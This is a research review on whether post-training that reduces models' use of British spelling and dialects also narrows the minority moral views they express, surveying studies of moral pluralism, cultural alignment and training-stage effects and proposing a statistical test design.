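Frequency is the best predictor of which variety of Portuguese models use by default and of their errors with Taiwanese words. It doesn't predict which models will switch to European Portuguese on request. In Spanish, it explains Spain's lead but not the order of the other countries. Stigma is the most plausible explanation for the penalty on African American Language, though rarity or clumsy conversion could produce the same result. Judging by their frequency in ordinary text, words like *underscore* should be rare in model output, but something in post-training made them common, and the raters' taste is the most plausible cause. For Nynorsk and the Arabic dialects, the evidence doesn't yet favour frequency, stigma or the raters' taste.

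Minority moral views can differ in the same ways. Some are uncommon in the training text, some offend many raters, and some may appeal to raters more than to the public. British spelling resembles only the first kind, so a better test would add text by real speakers of a stigmatised dialect and a few rare words that raters like. Researchers could then check which of these forms, if any, correlates with each kind of moral view.

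## Surveys of the moral views that models express

Researchers also need a score for moral views to test whether any of these forms of language predicts how a model treats minority moral views. Several groups have tried to produce one by comparing models' answers with those of forum users, survey respondents or recruited volunteers. Most of them find that models express a narrower range of views than people do, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how the researchers ask the question and count the answers.

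### Everyday dilemmas with many human judges

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask readers whether they behaved badly. Much of this forum is probably in models' training data, so they used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each post in neutral language and kept only the versions that the model could no longer identify as coming from the forum. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, or 32 per dilemma.

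Ten models from 2024 and early 2025 then judged each dilemma as many times as people had, saying whether the behaviour was acceptable and why. The researchers compared the percentage of people's verdicts that were "acceptable" with each model's percentage. The average gap ranged from 23 percentage points for OpenAI's o1 to 34 for DBRX, an open model from Databricks. Pooling the models' verdicts reduced the gap only to 22 points.

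The gap was widest on dilemmas that split people almost evenly, at about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the pool. If between 40% and 60% of people call something acceptable, a gap of 34 points means that the models gave one of the two verdicts at least 74% of the time on average. Russo and colleagues report that this verdict was usually "acceptable". This is good evidence of default collapse on contested questions.

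The averages over all dilemmas are harder to interpret. The dilemmas are spread evenly over levels of agreement from 50% to 100%, so a program that always gave the majority verdict would have an average gap of about 25 points. Seven of the ten models had larger average gaps, so on some dilemmas they must have given the majority verdict less often than people did. Even a model that matched people perfectly would show some gap, because two random groups of 32 from the same evenly split crowd differ by about 10 points on average.

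Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that people and models gave. A classifier picked out the values mentioned in each reason, and the researchers grouped these 3,783 expressions into 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2%. Nine values were on both lists, but the models relied on them far more. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The contrast was smaller within a single dilemma. On a scale where 0 means that every reason mentions the same value and 1 means that all values are equally common, people averaged 0.57 and models 0.46.

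Some of this difference may be vocabulary. A forum user who writes "it's his money" and a model that writes about "financial autonomy" could be making the same point, but a classifier is more likely to find autonomy in the model's version. Post-training gives models favourite words, such as *delve*, and a favourite moral word would look like a favourite value. Rewriting all the reasons in one style before classifying them would help to separate the two. (The same study narrowed both gaps with Dynamic Moral Profiling, a prompting method that supplies values people have cited in similar cases.)

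### How many viewpoints one answer covers

Most users see only one answer to their question. A model that condemned gambling in 60% of its answers and defended it in the rest could match public opinion exactly while showing each user only one side. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how many of the public's viewpoints a single answer covers.

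Researchers recruited 1,208 people who resembled the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 questions, on subjects from gun control to family life, and rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented their own view. Participants also voted on one another's statements, and software grouped those who voted alike into viewpoints. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold that viewpoint give the answer an average rating of at least 4.

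On average, the models covered 39% of the viewpoints, with little difference between the best and worst models. Weighting each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it raises the average to 48%. Weighting can matter much more for a single question. Participants had six viewpoints on gun control, and an answer that covered only two, held by 61% and 5% of participants, would score 33% unweighted and 66% weighted.

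Poole-Dayan and colleagues don't report coverage separately for large and small viewpoints, but their averages allow a rough estimate. A typical question had about six viewpoints, and 52% of participants held the largest. If coverage doesn't vary with the number of viewpoints, averages of 39% and 48% imply that the models covered the largest viewpoint about 60% of the time and each smaller one about 35% of the time. By this estimate, the models omitted minority views more often, but they also left the most popular view out of about two in five answers. Results for individual viewpoints are less reliable because only about 60 people answered each question, so the result for a viewpoint with 5% support depends on three people's ratings.

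A neutral answer can still leave out minority views. On the 15 questions that overlapped with an earlier study of political slant, the models that people had judged more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints. The correlation was −0.41 across only seven models, so it could easily be due to chance.

Results depend heavily on how a study defines coverage. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) counted a value as covered if the model mentioned it at all, which is much easier than satisfying the people who care about it. On clinical dilemmas, average coverage was 85% when weighted by physicians' preferences. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) split people's comments into separate claims and measured how many of them a model's answer included. Coverage fell once the user had revealed a belief.

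*POW* (2025) tested which political positions models would express, using tasks designed to draw out a stance indirectly. Most of the models seemed unable to argue for the authoritarian left or for the liberal right, which combines free markets with personal freedom.

### Differences between countries

Another test is whether a model reproduces the wide differences in moral attitudes between countries. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, using two international surveys. The World Values Survey covered 19 moral topics in 55 countries, and a 2013 Pew survey covered eight topics in 39 countries. For each country and topic, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to opposite statements, such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never".

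| | Variance in people's answers | Variance in five models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 0.075 | 0.004 to 0.021 |
| Pew, 2013 | 0.138 | 0.006 to 0.032 |

By these figures, people's attitudes varied at least three and a half times as much as the models' scores did. But the survey scale runs from −1 to 1, while a model's score is a difference between log-probabilities, so the ratio depends on how the researchers scale that difference. A more reliable result is that the models did not significantly reproduce which topics divide countries most. All five models are also tiny by today's standards (the largest, a version of GPT-2, has 774 million parameters), so the study is weak evidence about current assistants.

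Mohammadi and colleagues replaced missing answers and "don't know" in the survey data with 0, on a scale where 1 means "never justifiable". If the people who answered in some country averaged 5 and one in ten gave no answer, the country's score would fall to 4.5, so reluctance to answer would look like disapproval. An earlier study of the same surveys, *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (Papadopoulou, Mohammadi and Bagheri, 2024), scored "depends on situation" as −1 in the Pew data, the bottom of the scale.

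Papadopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that a country's average can hide its minority views. A country where everyone is lukewarm about divorce and a country split between strong supporters and opponents can have the same average. A model could therefore reproduce every national average without ever expressing a view that a third of a country holds.

### Before and after post-training

None of these comparisons shows whether post-training caused the narrowing. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early attempt to find out, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They asked nine base and tuned models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's surveys of Americans and recorded the probability each model gave to each option. They scored how closely these probabilities matched the answers of the public and of 60 demographic groups, with 1 as a perfect match.

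OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.77 for resemblance to both liberals and very conservative people. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, scored 0.72 for liberals and 0.66 for the very conservative, a drop about twice as large for the second group. On a typical question, text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of the probability to one option. The effect was not universal, since a tuned model from another company, AI21 Labs, scored almost the same as its base models. Santurkar and colleagues used the models the companies offered, which may have differed in more than tuning.

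*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison, using the base and post-trained versions of three recent open models. Each model answered 59 survey questions about economics many times in its own words, as if it were one member of the public or of a particular group. In a separate test, it estimated the percentage of people who would choose each option. The table shows the share of answers that would have to change to match the survey. Choosing among the options at random would score 27%.

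| Model family | Base, answering as individuals | Post-trained, answering as individuals | Base, estimating | Post-trained, estimating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26% | 46% | 24% | 21% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 28% | 29% |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 32B | 27% | 43% | 22% | 19% |

The post-trained models did much worse than chance when they answered as individuals, even though the researchers raised the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. But two of the three were better than their base versions at estimating public opinion. The post-trained models still had the information about how opinion divides, but their individual answers didn't reflect it. They also exaggerated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70%.

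The base models' lead comes partly from vagueness, since they did hardly better than random choice on this measure. But they clearly beat random choice on a second measure, which gives credit for choosing an option close to the right one. The questions were about economics, so the results may not apply to abortion or gambling.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) looked for the stage of post-training that changes a model's views. They trained small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models and asked them 550 questions on 11 contested topics at intervals during training. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

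Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 points in the smallest Llama model, with nearly all the change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, raised that model's share of supportive answers by 15 points and hardly changed the neutral share. Each shift reflected the slant of the training data. In the samples the researchers checked, 72% of the relevant text in WildChat was neutral and 67% of that in Alpaca was supportive. The creators of both datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions.

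Bhatia and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference tuning then changes little. This is too strong for some topics, because their own figures include a 27-point rise in support on climate change with SimPO, a relative of DPO, and a 20-point rise with reinforcement learning. But most changes were smaller, which the researchers plausibly attribute to standard preference datasets, where the winning and losing answers usually take the same stance and differ in style. They then wrote pairs of answers with opposite stances and trained the model to prefer the supportive ones. With these pairs, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged.

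As with spelling, a model can't learn about a feature from raters' choices when the compared answers share it. If these results hold for larger models, the choice of fine-tuning text may affect a model's moral views more than the penalty β does.

Pretraining text also matters. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.88 between the stances open models expressed on eight policy issues and those in their training data. This correlation shows that the models lean the same way as their data, but not whether they exaggerate the lean. If 60% of the text on each issue took one side and 95% of a model's answers took the same side, the directions would still match perfectly.

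### Verdicts that change with the question

A moral score is useful only if it stays about the same when researchers ask the question differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested for this consistency with 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. Four models chose among five verdicts: the narrator was at fault, the other party was, everyone was, nobody was, or there was too little information to say. The researchers then changed how they told the story or how they asked for the verdict.

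| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (asking again) | 4% to 13%, depending on the model |
| Trivial edits, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| Retelling from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system prompt, which comes before the user's message | 22.5% |
| Letting the model answer freely | 55.0% |

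Trivial edits changed the models' verdicts about as little as they could have, but other changes with no moral content affected many verdicts. Verdicts were least stable when a model had at first blamed nobody. In one dilemma, the narrator had questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious, and three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him.

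This instability affects the results of Russo and colleagues, because people judged the original posts and the models judged retellings. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling a dilemma without the forum's jargon changed 21% of verdicts when the retelling was in the first person and 27% when it was in the third. The changes were most common in ambiguous cases, where the gap between models and people was also widest, so the retellings may have caused part of that gap. Running the models on the original posts would show how much of the gap they caused, although some models may have memorised those posts.

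The models were consistently more lenient in free answers than in forced choices. They blamed the narrator in 38% of cases when forced to choose, but in 9% when answering freely. In another 21% of free answers they gave no verdict, often offering support and practical advice instead. A model that seems stern in a survey may therefore be lenient in conversation. Steering can also affect a model's choices and its free answers differently. Some of the models that Dierking and colleagues trained towards one side of a cultural disagreement could no longer choose the other side's option on request, but could still argue for it in their own words.

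Some of the 55% comes from classifying the free answers. Two people who sorted a sample of them into the five verdicts agreed on only 66%. They agreed on 89% when they judged only whether the answer blamed the narrator, so that simpler score would be more reliable but would lose some distinctions between views.

### Refusals and balanced answers

Anyone who scores free-form answers has to decide how to treat those that take no side. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) sorts answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other", which separates balanced answers from irrelevant ones, but scorers still have to choose how to turn those labels into a single score.

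Suppose that 70% of a population would answer yes to a question, and that a model's 100 answers are 30 yes, 10 no and 60 balanced between the two. If the researchers drop the balanced answers, 75% of the rest are yes, so amplification is 0.25 and the model underrepresents the minority. If they instead count each balanced answer as half a yes and half a no, the yes share is 60%, so amplification is −0.44 and the model overrepresents the minority.

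Whether a survey drops neutral answers can matter more after post-training, because fine-tuning on some text, such as WildChat, makes a model give more neutral answers. A comparison of base and tuned models that drops neutral answers would then discard many more answers from the tuned models.

Researchers can also lose answers by requiring them to be consistent. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, asked models for their stance on 4,600 social media posts by politicians in 23 countries. They excluded posts on which a model supported the politician's position under one kind of prompt and opposed it under another. This is sensible for finding a model's stable positions, but it would remove some of the most useful cases from a study of minority views, because a model that took each side half the time would mostly drop out of the results.

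The format also affects how often models avoid taking sides. Tuned models in the study by Santurkar and colleagues chose the "refused" option as rarely as 1 to 2% of the time, and the researchers left refusals out of the main score. Omitting them was reasonable for multiple-choice questions, but in free conversation it could exclude a fifth of the answers.

### Why moral views are harder to score than spelling

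"The word is color" and "The word is colour" mean the same thing and differ in one word, so a difference in their probabilities is fairly easy to interpret. Moral statements have no such matched pairs. Mohammadi and colleagues used sentences that are similar in form, but "always justifiable" and "never justifiable" differ in meaning and probably also in how common they are. On the World Values Survey topics, all five models had positive average scores, from 0.10 to 0.47, while people averaged −0.58. The models may have learned permissive views, or words like "right" and "good" may be more common than their opposites, whatever the topic. Running the same pairs with an invented word in place of the topic would help to distinguish these explanations.

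The reference population is also more open to dispute for moral views than for spelling. Russo and colleagues compared models with Reddit users who chose to comment on strangers' quarrels. Poole-Dayan and colleagues took 45 of their 60 questions from a dataset with contributors around the world, but only people in the United States supplied the viewpoints. If an answer left out an opinion that is common in Indonesia but absent from the US sample, the omission would not be counted. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that any such list of viewpoints depends on who proposed them, who judged them defensible and how those judges settled their disagreements. A spelling test also needs a reference population, but it doesn't require anyone to judge whether a spelling such as *colour* is defensible.

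Finally, removing errors can look like removing dissent. A dictionary shows that *colur* is a mistake and *colour* is not, but there is no comparable way to tell a mistaken moral verdict from an unpopular one. Suppose that 95% of careful readers think a narrator did nothing wrong, and that one commenter in ten misreads the post and answers at random. The minority verdict then makes up 9.5% of the comments, although only 5% of careful readers hold it. A model that matched the careful readers exactly would have an amplification score of 0.69 even though it suppressed no real disagreement.

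Random misreading has little effect when opinion is closely divided. It would turn a 55/45 split into 54.5/45.5, so it can't explain why models' verdicts on the most contested Reddit dilemmas were so one-sided. But commenters may have filled in missing facts differently, for example by assuming that an argument was the first of its kind or the tenth. If a model's verdicts always reflected the same assumed facts, they would seem to leave out a minority moral view when what they left out was a different account of what happened. Asking people what they thought had happened, as well as who was at fault, would help to separate moral disagreement from disagreement about the facts.

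## Studies that measure language and opinion in the same systems

Even with an imperfect moral score, researchers could test whether the models that lose regional forms also lose minority views by measuring both in the same models. Nobody seems to have done this for British spelling. The closest studies compare opinion with other measures of a model's language, such as how well it understands Nigerian English or how good its Danish is.

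### Understanding a dialect and agreeing with a country

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested nine open models with about 7 billion parameters in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. Two were the base models Llama 2 and Mistral, and the other seven were assistants developers had built from them, including some from an intermediate stage of training. All nine are now several generations old.

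The researchers tested dialect with transcripts of a guessing game in American, Indian and Nigerian English. One player gave hints about a secret word and the other tried to guess it. The researchers cut off each transcript just before the correct guess and asked the model for the word.

The base Llama model was right about 5% of the time and the base Mistral model about 8%, and their accuracy differed between dialects by about one percentage point. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy on every dialect, but most on American English. In OpenChat, which started from Mistral, it raised accuracy by 36 points on American English, 28 on Nigerian English and 20 on Indian English. Preference tuning changed accuracy much less. After training, accuracy differed between dialects by as much as 17.1 points.

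Training may have revealed part of this gap rather than created it, because a base model's low score may only mean that it rarely made a guess. If Mistral had already understood the dialects as well as OpenChat later did, but made a real guess in only 18% of games, it would have scored about 8% on American English and 5% on Indian English. That three-point gap is wider than the one Ryan and colleagues found for Mistral, so training probably added to the disparity, though by less than the raw figures suggest. Players in different countries may also have given different kinds of hints, with references that are rare in American text.

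More importantly, the game measures comprehension, so these results don't show whether training flattens dialect forms in a model's own writing.

Ryan and colleagues also gave the models 245 survey questions that pollsters had asked in seven countries, and compared the probability the models assigned to each answer with the public's responses. Llama 2's answers were 0.3 points closer to Americans' than to Jordanians', and this gap grew to 4.5 points in the finished assistant, Llama 2 Chat. The same gap between Americans and Chinese respondents grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerians' than to Americans', but Llama 2 Chat's were 3.5 points closer to Americans'. The other assistants shifted in similar ways. Agreement with Germany and Australia did not change significantly relative to agreement with the United States.

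Language and opinion therefore both moved towards the United States, as expected if the same training affects both. However, only the United States and Nigeria appear in both parts of the study, and the opinion test did not include India, where the dialect gap was widest. The four finished assistants come from two base models, which is far too few to show that a larger dialect gap goes with a larger shift in opinion.

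The same training gave the opposite result on a different measure of language, a reading test in nine languages. It significantly improved the models' scores in most of the languages and never significantly reduced them. One likely reason is that 13% of the fine-tuning data for Tülu, one of the assistants, was not in English, although its developers had meant to train it on English. Someone who measured language with this test would have concluded that linguistic minorities gained while the models' opinions became more American.

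Finally, Ryan and colleagues tested whether a reward model's opinions carry over to the model it is used to tune. They took 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which one has the best flag, and had the reward model for the assistant Starling score the same answer with each of 181 countries filled in. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with American opinion in a 2017 Gallup poll. But Starling ranked countries much as its Mistral base model did. The researchers suggest that the reward model had little influence because questions like these did not come up during tuning. They ranked countries for Starling by the probability of each sentence, so they could have missed a change in the answers it writes.

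If they are right, a reward model could affect spelling more than moral views. Long answers on almost any subject can contain words like *colour*, but only some training prompts concern gambling or abortion. A reward model that gave higher scores to American spelling and to answers condemning gambling might change a language model's spelling without changing its view of gambling.

### Varied wording with similar meaning

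Wording and meaning can also move in opposite directions, as Karouzos and colleagues found when Olmo 3 wrote stories. They found the same pattern when they tested how models handle contested topics, using 500 prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations between language models and a diverse group of people.

The table shows results for the two lines of Olmo 3 at successive stages of training. Variety of meaning is the average distance between 16 answers to the same prompt, calculated by a program that represents each answer's meaning as a list of numbers. Variety of wording reflects how many different words and phrases the answers contain. A contradiction score above 1 means that the answers contradict one another more than they imply one another.

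| Version | Meaning, 15 tasks (% of base) | Meaning, PRISM | Wording, PRISM | Contradiction, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 0.408 | 0.24 | 1.09 |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 0.100 | 0.72 | 1.04 |
| Think, after DPO | 34% | 0.089 | 0.76 | 1.07 |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 38% | 0.091 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 62% | 0.141 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
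| Instruct, after DPO | 39% | 0.096 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 34% | 0.090 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

On the PRISM prompts, the variety of meaning in both lines' answers fell by 78%, while their wording became about three times as varied. Someone who looked only at the wording would have expected a wider range of answers.

The loss doesn't seem to come from reinforcement learning alone. Six other versions of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, and they kept 90% to 98% of the base model's variety of meaning on PRISM. But they answered only 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 93% for Think.

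These results are a reason not to infer a model's range of moral views from the variety of its wording. They don't refute a spelling test, because such a test measures how often a model uses a regional variant, which is separate from how varied its wording is. A model could repeat one sentence 16 times and write *colour* in half of the copies. The base model's low score for wording may also come partly from repetition, which is common when base models write at a low temperature.

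Variety of meaning doesn't measure moral views either. "Gambling is wrong" and "gambling is not wrong" are close in subject and wording, so a program that compares meanings may treat them as similar. The final Think and Instruct models had almost identical scores for variety of meaning on PRISM, yet Think's answers still contradicted one another on balance and Instruct's did not. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether Think's contradictions reflected different moral positions or incoherence. To find out, someone would have to classify the position each answer takes.

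*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) measured how strongly models preferred each value in short answers to everyday dilemmas, and compared this with how repetitive their arguments for that value were. Models tended to use more varied language when arguing for the values they preferred. The link was weakest in olmo-7b, which had no clear preferences. This correlation is across values within each model, so it doesn't show that models with more varied wording support a wider range of values.

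### Command of a language and agreement with its speakers

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether a model that writes good Danish, for example, has also learned what Danes think. They used three of Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine a survey of random people on some topic, with the language of the prompt as the only clue to the country. They then compared the share of imaginary people in favour with the share in the World Values Survey.

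Gemma models with a better command of the language agreed more closely with the population in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English. There was no significant relationship in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the more capable models agreed significantly less with the population. However, each of these results depends on only three models, and models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides their command of Dutch.

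Models that gave similar answers to differently worded prompts matched the population more closely, and this consistency predicted agreement better than command of the language did. Part of this effect is statistical, because random variation in a score weakens its correlation with anything else. Even the best matches had a correlation of only about 0.4.

The models' tendency towards American values also varied by language. Compared with the values of each language's native speakers, all six models were closer to American values in English, five in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. A single moral score for each model would average over these differences.

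Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, asked ten American and Chinese models to answer a values survey as an average person from each of 20 countries. The answers for all the countries were close to a global average. By the researchers' measure, the models matched the United States best by a wide margin, and even the Chinese models matched it better than they matched China. How well the models matched a country correlated strongly with the share of web content in its main language, so that share may be a common cause of bias in language and in values.

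The United States is so far ahead on both the amount of web content and how closely models match its values that it could produce much of this correlation by itself. Even if the correlation across countries is sound, a spelling test has to compare models. The amount of web text could explain why models favour both American spelling and American values without explaining why one model favours them more than another trained on much the same text.

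### People who write with a model's help

A model that suggests words as people type can influence both their language and what they write about. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. About half of the participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o.

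The suggestions made Indian and American writing more alike. Average similarity between the two groups' texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. A simple classifier identified a writer's country 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% of the time with them. For the leave request, which didn't call for mentioning food or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Indians also moved towards the Americans' natural style more than Americans moved towards theirs. The similarity test overstates the certainty of its result because it treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent when only 118 people wrote them, but the classifier results support the same conclusion.

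The evidence for a change in content is weaker. Three of the 36 Indians who saw suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, and none of the 24 who wrote without them did. If the suggestions had made no difference, all three people who chose sushi would still have been in the group that saw them about one time in five. The share who chose an Indian public figure was 54% without suggestions and 44% with them, which could also easily be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues found more suggestive evidence by reading the essays. Without help, Indians described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while essays written with suggestions tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

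With the suggestions, the Indians' vocabulary became as varied as the Americans', while their descriptions became more generic. This resembles the pattern in Olmo 3.

None of the four tasks called for a moral opinion. Counting spellings in the essays wouldn't give a reliable score either, because the instructions used the American spelling in the question about the writer's "favorite" food. Indian writers used that spelling even in the published examples written without AI.

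In the randomised trials reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), help from a language model made people's writing more alike and changed the views they expressed. This is good evidence that one cause can affect both style and opinion. To show that style predicts opinion, the researchers would also need to find that the people whose style changed most also changed their views most.

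### Existing measurements of each half

*Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) has already measured the language half of a direct test. The study used 287 requests in several varieties of English, each paired with a version in standard American English. It gave them to every released training stage of ten open models and measured how far the replies followed the user's variety. A score of 1 means that the two replies in a pair differed as much as the requests did, and 0 means that they didn't differ at all.

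OLMo 2 7B scored 0.171 for British spelling as a base model, 0.120 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.058 after DPO and 0.060 after reinforcement learning. The score fell between the earliest and latest versions in 16 of the 17 models for which Kou and colleagues list both. For the grammar of African American English, the base version of OLMo 2 7B scored only 0.022, so the score had little room to fall.

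OLMo 2 7B mostly stopped using African American English by default, but it could still use it when asked. When Kou and colleagues asked the model to reply in the dialect after DPO, it used the dialect's features at 57% of their rate in authentic text, compared with 0.9% in its ordinary replies to the same users.

They also found that similar replies can hide differences in training. They compared how DPO had changed the probability of two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in standard English. After they adjusted for how likely each reply already was, the change favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten models. The analysis they had planned in advance gave a clear result in only two models. The same method might work for moral views. Even if a model condemns gambling in every answer, researchers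 could check whether a stage of training made the opposite verdict less probable.

Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning largely set a model's moral views, and that ordinary preference tuning changed most of them little. The spelling score of OLMo 2 7B fell by 30% during supervised fine-tuning and by another 52% during DPO, a form of preference tuning. If both results held in the same model, its spelling would keep changing after its moral views had mostly settled, so its final spelling score would be a poor guide to those views. But Bhatia and colleagues trained different models on different data, so this possibility still needs to be tested in a single model.

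A few models appear in more than one study. Kou and colleagues found that Tülu 2 7B and Zephyr both became less likely to follow British spelling, and Ryan and colleagues found that both moved towards American opinion. This agreement is weak evidence of a link between spelling and opinion, because nearly every model in each study shifted in the same direction. Olmo 3 7B gives less support for a link, since its British spelling score fell by only 23% between the base model and the end of DPO, while its variety of meaning on PRISM fell by more than three quarters.

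### A direct test

The missing study would take one spelling score and one moral score from every checkpoint (a version of a model saved at a particular stage of training). The spelling score would measure how much the model amplifies American spelling in long answers, counting only words with two regional forms. The moral score would measure how much it amplifies the majority view on questions that divide a named population and on which developers have no obvious policy, such as gambling. The researchers would word each question in several ways and record balanced answers and refusals separately. They would also ask the model for British spelling and for the minority view, to measure how well it can be steered as well as what it does by default.

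A spelling score has to differ between models to be useful as a predictor. Yang found that dialect text was harder to predict by about the same amount whatever the model's family or size, which would make that measure almost useless. Kou and colleagues' measure looks better, because the final scores for British spelling ranged from 0.034 to 0.099 across the 17 models.

The study should also control for model size and for a general loss of variety in answers. Otherwise, spelling might seem to predict moral views just because some models give the most common answer to everything. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) provides a measure of this tendency that takes little effort to run. Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, eight times each, and scored how unusual each model's answers were compared with those of the other models. For the prompt "Name a tree", 95% of the answers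 were *oak*. Parikh merged different spellings of the same answer, so spelling differences wouldn't affect the control.

When Parikh removed the census's one-word limit and scored the first answer in each reply, the models' new scores had a rank correlation of only 0.58 with their old ones. Both sets of scores measured the same tendency on the same categories, so a correlation between spelling and moral views would probably be weaker.

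Comparing stages within a model can produce a strong but spurious correlation, because training reduces many things at once. At the four stages, OLMo 2 7B's scores for British spelling were 0.171, 0.120, 0.058 and 0.060, and Olmo 3 Instruct's scores for variety of meaning on PRISM were 0.408, 0.141, 0.096 and 0.090. These two lists correlate at 0.92, although they come from different models. A sound analysis would compare model families at the same stage to test whether families that lost more British spelling than average during DPO also lost more minority views than average.

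The main problem is therefore the small number of families. The ten models that Kou and colleagues followed through every stage belong to five families, and the Allen Institute for AI made four of them. Nayeem and Rafiei measured how many extra tokens British spelling needs in five families, which would not be a larger sample.

With n families, a correlation is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds t/√(t² + n − 2), where t is the critical value of Student's t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. Each control variable removes one more degree of freedom. The table gives the smallest significant correlation without controls and with controls for size and general loss of variety.

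| Families | No controls | Two controls |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.997 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

With five families and both controls, only a nearly perfect correlation would count. With 30, a moderate one would be enough.

Noise in the scores raises the number of families required. If the true correlation were 0.6 and both scores were perfectly reliable, about 20 families would give an 80% chance of detecting it, before any controls. If repeated spelling scores correlate at 0.9 with the original ones, but repeated moral scores correlate at only 0.5, the expected correlation falls to 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or 0.40, and the study needs about 46 families. Asking each moral question more often, and in more ways, would be easier than finding another 26 families.

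Few developers release versions from every stage of training, so a large study would have to rely mostly on finished models. Parikh's 105 models came from more than twenty laboratories. Researchers could use the five fully documented families to see when each score changes, and the larger group to test whether spelling helps predict moral scores. They would fit the relationship on some developers' models and predict the moral scores of the rest, first from size and Parikh's score, then with the spelling score added. Spelling would be worth measuring only if adding it clearly reduced the prediction error.

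## Experiments that change one and watch the other

Even across many models, a correlation between spelling scores and moral scores could come from a common cause, such as the mix of text in the training data. To find out whether one affects the other, researchers have to change one, keep everything else the same, and measure the other. They can do this in the prompt, by changing the spelling or dialect of a question, or in training, by teaching a model a spelling convention or a moral value.

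### Does the spelling of a question change the answer?

The best answer to "What color is a football?" is probably brown, but if the user writes *colour*, it is probably black and white. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce implicit personalisation, in which a model infers something about users from how they write and adapts its answer.

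One study tested seven models on 1,650 questions that Americans and Britons might answer differently. Half were factual and half asked for opinions, such as whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. GPT-4 worked regional words into each question, and the researchers then swapped these words for their counterparts in the other variety of English. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between a model's two answers averaged 0.83 to 0.85. For all seven models, similarity was significantly below a threshold the researchers had set.

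This result doesn't show that spelling changed the answers. The list of 203 word pairs mixes spellings such as *color* and *colour* with vocabulary such as *metro* and *tube*, and the study has no separate result for spelling. Models' answers also vary when the question stays the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that 4% to 13% of moral verdicts changed when they asked again. A fair comparison would swap words with no regional association, such as *begin* and *start*, and check whether the answers changed less. The similarity score doesn't measure direction either, so the British wording may not have moved answers towards British opinion. Researchers could check this, because Jin and colleagues chose opinion questions that already had survey answers from both countries.

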